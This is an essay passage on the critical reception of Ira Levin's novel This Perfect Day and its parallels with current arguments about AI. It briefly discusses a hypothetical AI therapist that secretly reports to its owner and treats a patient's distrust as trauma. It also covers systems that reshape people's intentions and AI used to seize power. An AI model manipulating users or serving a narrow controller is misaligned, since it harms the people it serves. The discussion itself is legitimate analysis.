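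## How readers and writers on AI have used the novel

Early reviewers of *This Perfect Day* disagreed sharply, partly over whether Levin had added anything to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*. Libertarians have praised the book since the 1970s. Writers on AI have hardly used it, though some of their current arguments resemble its plot.

### "Son of Brave New World"

The Kirkus review, which ends with the word "Uni-vacuous," found the novel as lifeless as the society in it. The reviewer complained that the story never gets beyond its opening premises and that Levin was counting on his name to sell it.

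Joanna Russ, a science-fiction writer and critic, was ruder. Reviewing the book in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* for February 1971, she pretended its title was "Son of Brave New World" and called it "smooth as Crisco", a cooking fat. Her serious objection, borrowed from George Bernard Shaw's complaint about stage plays, was that all the novel's conclusions are foregone. She thought this a worse moral fault than implausibility or lack of skill.

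The charge is partly fair, because the novel is about choosing for oneself. Levin leaves little doubt that Chip should fight Uni, so a reader can reach the end without making a hard choice. But Levin seems to have wanted more than an easy victory, since he also gives the Family peace and real contentment, and gives Wei a decent argument.

Critics in later reference books thought better of the novel's craft. Cherry Wilder, in *Twentieth-Century Science-Fiction Writers* (1986), thought the utopia's ideology was weak but the writing and invention were good. David Pringle gave the novel two stars out of four in *The Ultimate Guide to Science Fiction* (1990), calling it a slick update of Huxley, "lacking in originality but very professionally put together."

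Levin owes both the islands for misfits and the promotion of rebels to Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932). Huxley's world state keeps people happy with a drug and sends misfits to islands. Mustapha Mond, one of its ten Controllers, was once a troublesome young scientist who had to choose between an island and a place among the rulers. One of the misfits he sends away picks the Falklands, which are also on Levin's list of islands.

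Levin combined the two ideas, so that the islands supply the recruits and attacking the computer is their entrance test. He also added a ruler who admits that he enjoys control, and the computer itself, which Huxley's state lacks. Readers interested in AI will care most about these additions, so the charge of unoriginality matters less here than it did to reviewers of science fiction.

In his 1975 review, *Levin, "This Perfect Day"*, Ralph Raico called the novel's execution "flawless" and put it among the books he would very much like to have written. He thought it better than Huxley's and Orwell's dystopias in plot, style and characters, and also as a forecast. He thought Orwell had drawn too heavily on Stalin and Huxley had confused state control with consumer pleasure. Levin had extended trends that Raico saw around him, including the misuse of computers and drugs, a sentimental ideology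 of "love" that crushes individuals, and a merger of Christian and Marxist creeds.

This has held up unevenly as a forecast. No merged church of Christ and Marx has appeared, but the worry about computers looks more justified now than it did in 1975.

### A libertarian favourite

According to Raico, the novel was by then an underground sensation among libertarians, who recommended it to one another. Libertarians still admired it when Levin died in 2007, and the economics blog Cafe Hayek ranked it with *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, *Animal Farm* and *Brave New World* for making readers feel the dangers of collectivism "in their guts".

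In 1992 the Libertarian Futurist Society, a group of science-fiction fans, put *This Perfect Day* in its Prometheus Hall of Fame, which honours older fiction. The next year it chose Ursula K. Le Guin's *The Dispossessed*, whose heroes come from an anarchist society without private property, so the award is better evidence that Levin's novel is hostile to authority than that it argues for free markets.

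In the society's appreciation of the book, Grossberg writes that it was "widely acclaimed" on publication as one of the best dystopian novels ever written. The reviews by Kirkus and Russ show that this acclaim was far from general.

Grossberg's main idea comes from Thomas Szasz, a libertarian psychiatrist who warned of a "therapeutic state", a government that treats unwelcome behaviour as illness and can therefore control people in the name of their health without having to convict them of anything. The description fits the Family very well, including its advisers and its use of the word "sick". Raico had already noticed the likeness to Szasz in 1975.

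Grossberg is less convincing when he adds that UniComp dictates to people just as Lenin, Stalin, Hitler and Mao did. Those men's subjects had good reason to be afraid, while the Family's members look forward to their treatments. Szasz's objection is stronger because it still applies when the patients are happy.

Libertarians have also been interested in Levin's link with Ayn Rand, for which the evidence is mostly other people's memories. Barbara Branden, Rand's biographer, wrote in 1986 that Levin was one of the accomplished adults who began to join Rand's circle of friends in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Nathaniel Branden said Levin was not part of the circle. Jeff Riggenbach, who collected these accounts for Mises Daily, also asked the novelist Erika Holzer, a member of Rand's inner circle in the mid-1960s. She could only suggest that Levin might have met Rand after a lecture or visited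 her apartment once.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Levin could have attended lectures and visited occasionally, and his hosts could have differed on whether he was a friend or an outsider. The accounts support an interest in Rand's ideas and slight personal contact. None shows that Rand influenced this novel or that Levin called himself a libertarian.

Riggenbach thinks the novel itself is enough to settle whether Rand influenced Levin, since even a cursory glance shows Levin's exposure to her politics. But he also thinks Levin makes an economic blunder. Chip counts bankers and share-traders among the "non-productive members" of the old world, and Riggenbach says they are productive. Rand would have agreed, since *Atlas Shrugged* (1957) has a banker among its heroes. But Chip has only ever known a planned economy, so the mistake may be his rather than Levin's.

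The two plots also have opposite outcomes. The collectivist economy in *Atlas Shrugged* collapses after the ablest people withdraw to a hidden valley, whereas the collectivist state in *This Perfect Day* hires back the ablest people after they escape to islands. If Levin was answering Rand, his point was that a clever regime would win the strikers back by offering them more.

### Walton's objection

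Raico calls Chip "a brave Adam, easy to love", and Grossberg finds him more human and more admirable as the story goes on, but neither mentions that Chip rapes Lilac.

Jo Walton writes in Reactor that she first read the novel at seven or eight and reread it often as a teenager. She remembered that Chip and Lilac fell in love and escaped together. When she returned to the book as an adult, the rape "blindsided" her, and she could hardly believe she had forgotten it. It is the main reason she can't recommend the novel wholeheartedly, although she still finds the book almost impossible to put down.

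Walton objects as much to the aftermath, in which Lilac settles down with Chip and loves him, as to the scene. She finds this particularly bad because the Family otherwise treats men and women so equally. It is also odd from a writer whose next novel, *The Stepford Wives*, has what Riggenbach calls broadly feminist implications.

Walton's objection stands because Levin shows no lasting damage from Chip's rape of Lilac, either to her or to Chip's opinion of himself, and gives the couple a marriage and a son. A defender could say that Levin wanted to show the harm that freedom can do. The treatments hold down aggression and desire, and Chip commits the rape, the worst act of his life, soon after he gets free of them. The scene would then be evidence for Wei, who says that untreated people are selfish and aggressive. But a novelist who meant that would have let the damage last. The book lets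 Chip off very lightly, which also weakens the libertarian praise of him.

### Few direct uses in writing on AI

Reviewers and fans often call UniComp an AI. Grossberg did so in 2020, and Mal Warwick on Books includes the novel in a list of two dozen good books about artificial intelligence. The site's review ends by declaring that humanity has triumphed over artificial intelligence. That conclusion is strange, since Chip mainly defeats a group of other people, and the same review explains that UniComp makes no decisions on its own.

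In November 2025 a reader wrote to the *Dallas Morning News* to recommend the novel to anyone who had not yet realised what letting AI "run rampant" would mean. *This Perfect Day (Book)*, a page on Levin's official site, describes the story as closely matching the present. It also suggests that the "red pill" in the film *The Matrix* may have come from a red capsule that Chip receives to help him see the world as it is. The site exists partly to promote Levin, and the capsule is weak evidence of a link. In all these cases the novel serves as a general warning.

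Researchers on AI risk have made little direct use of the book, if any, and no well-known argument in the field depends on it. Neither LessWrong nor the Effective Altruism Forum, two websites where they often debate, seems to have a post about it. A passing mention may well appear on the blog Overcoming Bias, on the old transhumanist mailing lists, or in papers on an "AI nanny", a proposed system that would watch over humanity and hold back dangerous technology.

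These writers use other fiction instead. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) introduces its conclusion with a passage about Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, a 1920s Russian dystopia whose people have become predictable and completely happy. The LessWrong essay *varieties of doom* discusses *Friendship Is Optimal*, a novella in which a superintelligence satisfies people's values "through friendship and ponies" and creates new friends for each of them. In Literary Hub's *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence to Make Us All Happy?*, the novelist Deni Ellis Béchard describes his own story, in which an AI permanently separates people from one another to protect them. Several technology executives, including Elon Musk and Sam Altman, have said they like Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which superintelligent machines look after a utopia.

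Levin is less famous than Huxley or Orwell as a writer of dystopias, which probably explains much of his absence from writing on AI. Another likely reason is that researchers on AI risk have worried most about machines that disobey, and the computer in his novel is obedient.

### Comparisons with current arguments

The comparisons from here on do not come from the authors named, who make their cases without Levin.

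*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* is the closest match to the novel. Changing people's intentions is sometimes easier than changing the world to satisfy them, so a system that tries to satisfy intentions may drift towards changing them, even if it has perfect information about what people want. The paper's examples include content recommenders that polarise their users and make them more predictable.

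UniComp openly takes the second way. It refuses Karl his notebooks, and it adjusts a member's drugs when his wants become a nuisance. Anyone who judged the Family only by how many wishes went unmet would rate it a great success. But somebody in the novel decided to drug people, while in the paper the loss of agency can come from a system whose makers never intended it, so Levin's villain is easier to find and blame.

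A comment in a LessWrong thread describes something even closer to the advisers. The pseudonymous user the gears to ascension (2023) started the thread, titled *"Benevolent [ie, Ruler] AI is a bad idea" and a suggested alternative*. A commenter called Viliam likes the idea of an AI therapist but expects it to report everything to the company that owns it. He imagines it explaining that a patient's distrust of the company is a childhood trauma to overcome. The Family likewise treats a refusal as a symptom. But Viliam could stop using the therapist, unlike Chip, who has to see his adviser every week.

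*Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (Persson and Savulescu, 2016) defends using drugs and other biomedical means to make people behave better. It also discusses an imaginary "God Machine", a computer that predicts people's decisions and prevents the atrocious ones. The philosopher John Harris objected that such measures would undercut both freedom and moral reasoning. Persson and Savulescu concede that merely blocking a wrong choice is not moral enhancement in their sense, because it takes away freedom and leaves the person's motives unchanged.

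UniComp blocks choices at the scanner and changes motives through the treatments. The God Machine would be far less intrusive, since it would leave people alone until they decided on something terrible. The Family's members have gentler motives than most people, but it is doubtful whether this makes them more moral. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow argues that calling such drugs "moral enhancement" presupposes a contested account of what it means to act morally. On that account, he says, alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana could also make people more moral. The novel supports him, since a treated member will not hit anyone but will report a friend and do nothing to stop everyone he knows from being killed at age 62.

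**Value lock-in.** A "singleton", in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term, is a single power that dominates the world. Some researchers have expected a self-improving AI to become one and to fix its values on the future for good. Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* argues that this is impossible, roughly as follows:

1. A value system depends on assumptions about the world, and a successful one changes the world until those assumptions no longer hold.
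2. A large system needs specialised parts, and the parts develop interests of their own.
3. A power with no outside enemy has nothing to make its parts cooperate, so they end up fighting, and the original values are lost.

The first step fits the Family less well, because Wei keeps its members so uniform and incurious that new situations seldom test its values. The third step fits the novel better. Palladium predicts that even a superintelligent dictator will eventually rule less effectively as others learn to evade him, and in the novel a programmer whom Wei trusted ends UniComp's rule from inside.

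"Eventually" is little comfort, however, because the Family lasts about 172 years, nearly three of its members' lifetimes, and most people born into it die in it. An AI might last longer than UniComp, because its owners could keep copies of it in many places. Palladium replies that copies might come to disagree, perhaps violently, which is one danger that a ruler with a single machine avoids.

**Small groups seizing power.** Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), a podcast episode with Malo Bourgon, discusses why superintelligence would give unprecedented power to whoever controlled it. One reason is that dictators have always depended on soldiers, clerks and informers, who can desert or refuse an order. A ruler whose machines did this work would no longer need them. In the novel, Wei still needs billions of human workers, but he drugs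 them so that they never refuse.

The comparison fails here because AI could lead to something harsher than the novel describes. The Family needs its members' labour, so it keeps them healthy until they begin to consume more than they contribute. If AI did nearly all the work, a ruler who applied the same rule might find that most people do so from birth.

In the LessWrong thread, a user called mako yass argues that a benevolent ruling AI would use its position to hand power back to people, and doubts that anyone would try to build one with the character of a dictator. The gears to ascension replies, in effect, that of course someone would. The gears to ascension also thinks that plans which start by centralising power cannot give lasting guarantees to people far from the centre, and would prefer an AI that offers a copy of itself to everyone and is open to inspection. Wei is a good example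 for this side, because he has had well over a century to hand power back and has not done so, and he plans to live for ever.

Viliam's opposing point, which is harder to answer, is that even an AI that only stopped murder and torture would need more power than anyone who wanted to commit them. If one group refuses to build such a system, a less scrupulous one may build it anyway. Levin's islands don't help much with this problem, because people there are free but have very little protection from bullies.

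None of this requires a machine with aims of its own. Much AI alignment research is about building systems that do what their makers intend and accept their corrections. UniComp does both for Wei. Readers can therefore learn a good deal from the novel about an AI that stays under the wrong person's control, but little about one that escapes control.

**Keeping humans in charge.** Requiring a human to make the final decisions is too weak a safeguard against machine rule by itself, because Wei, a human, already makes them for the Family. Requiring that people also be able to vote the decision-maker out would exclude him.

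Another safeguard would be to let AI complete tasks but not govern. That distinction is hard to apply to UniComp, which mostly does small jobs such as approving a notebook, choosing a posting or setting a dose. Each could count as a task, but together they determine almost everything about a member's life.
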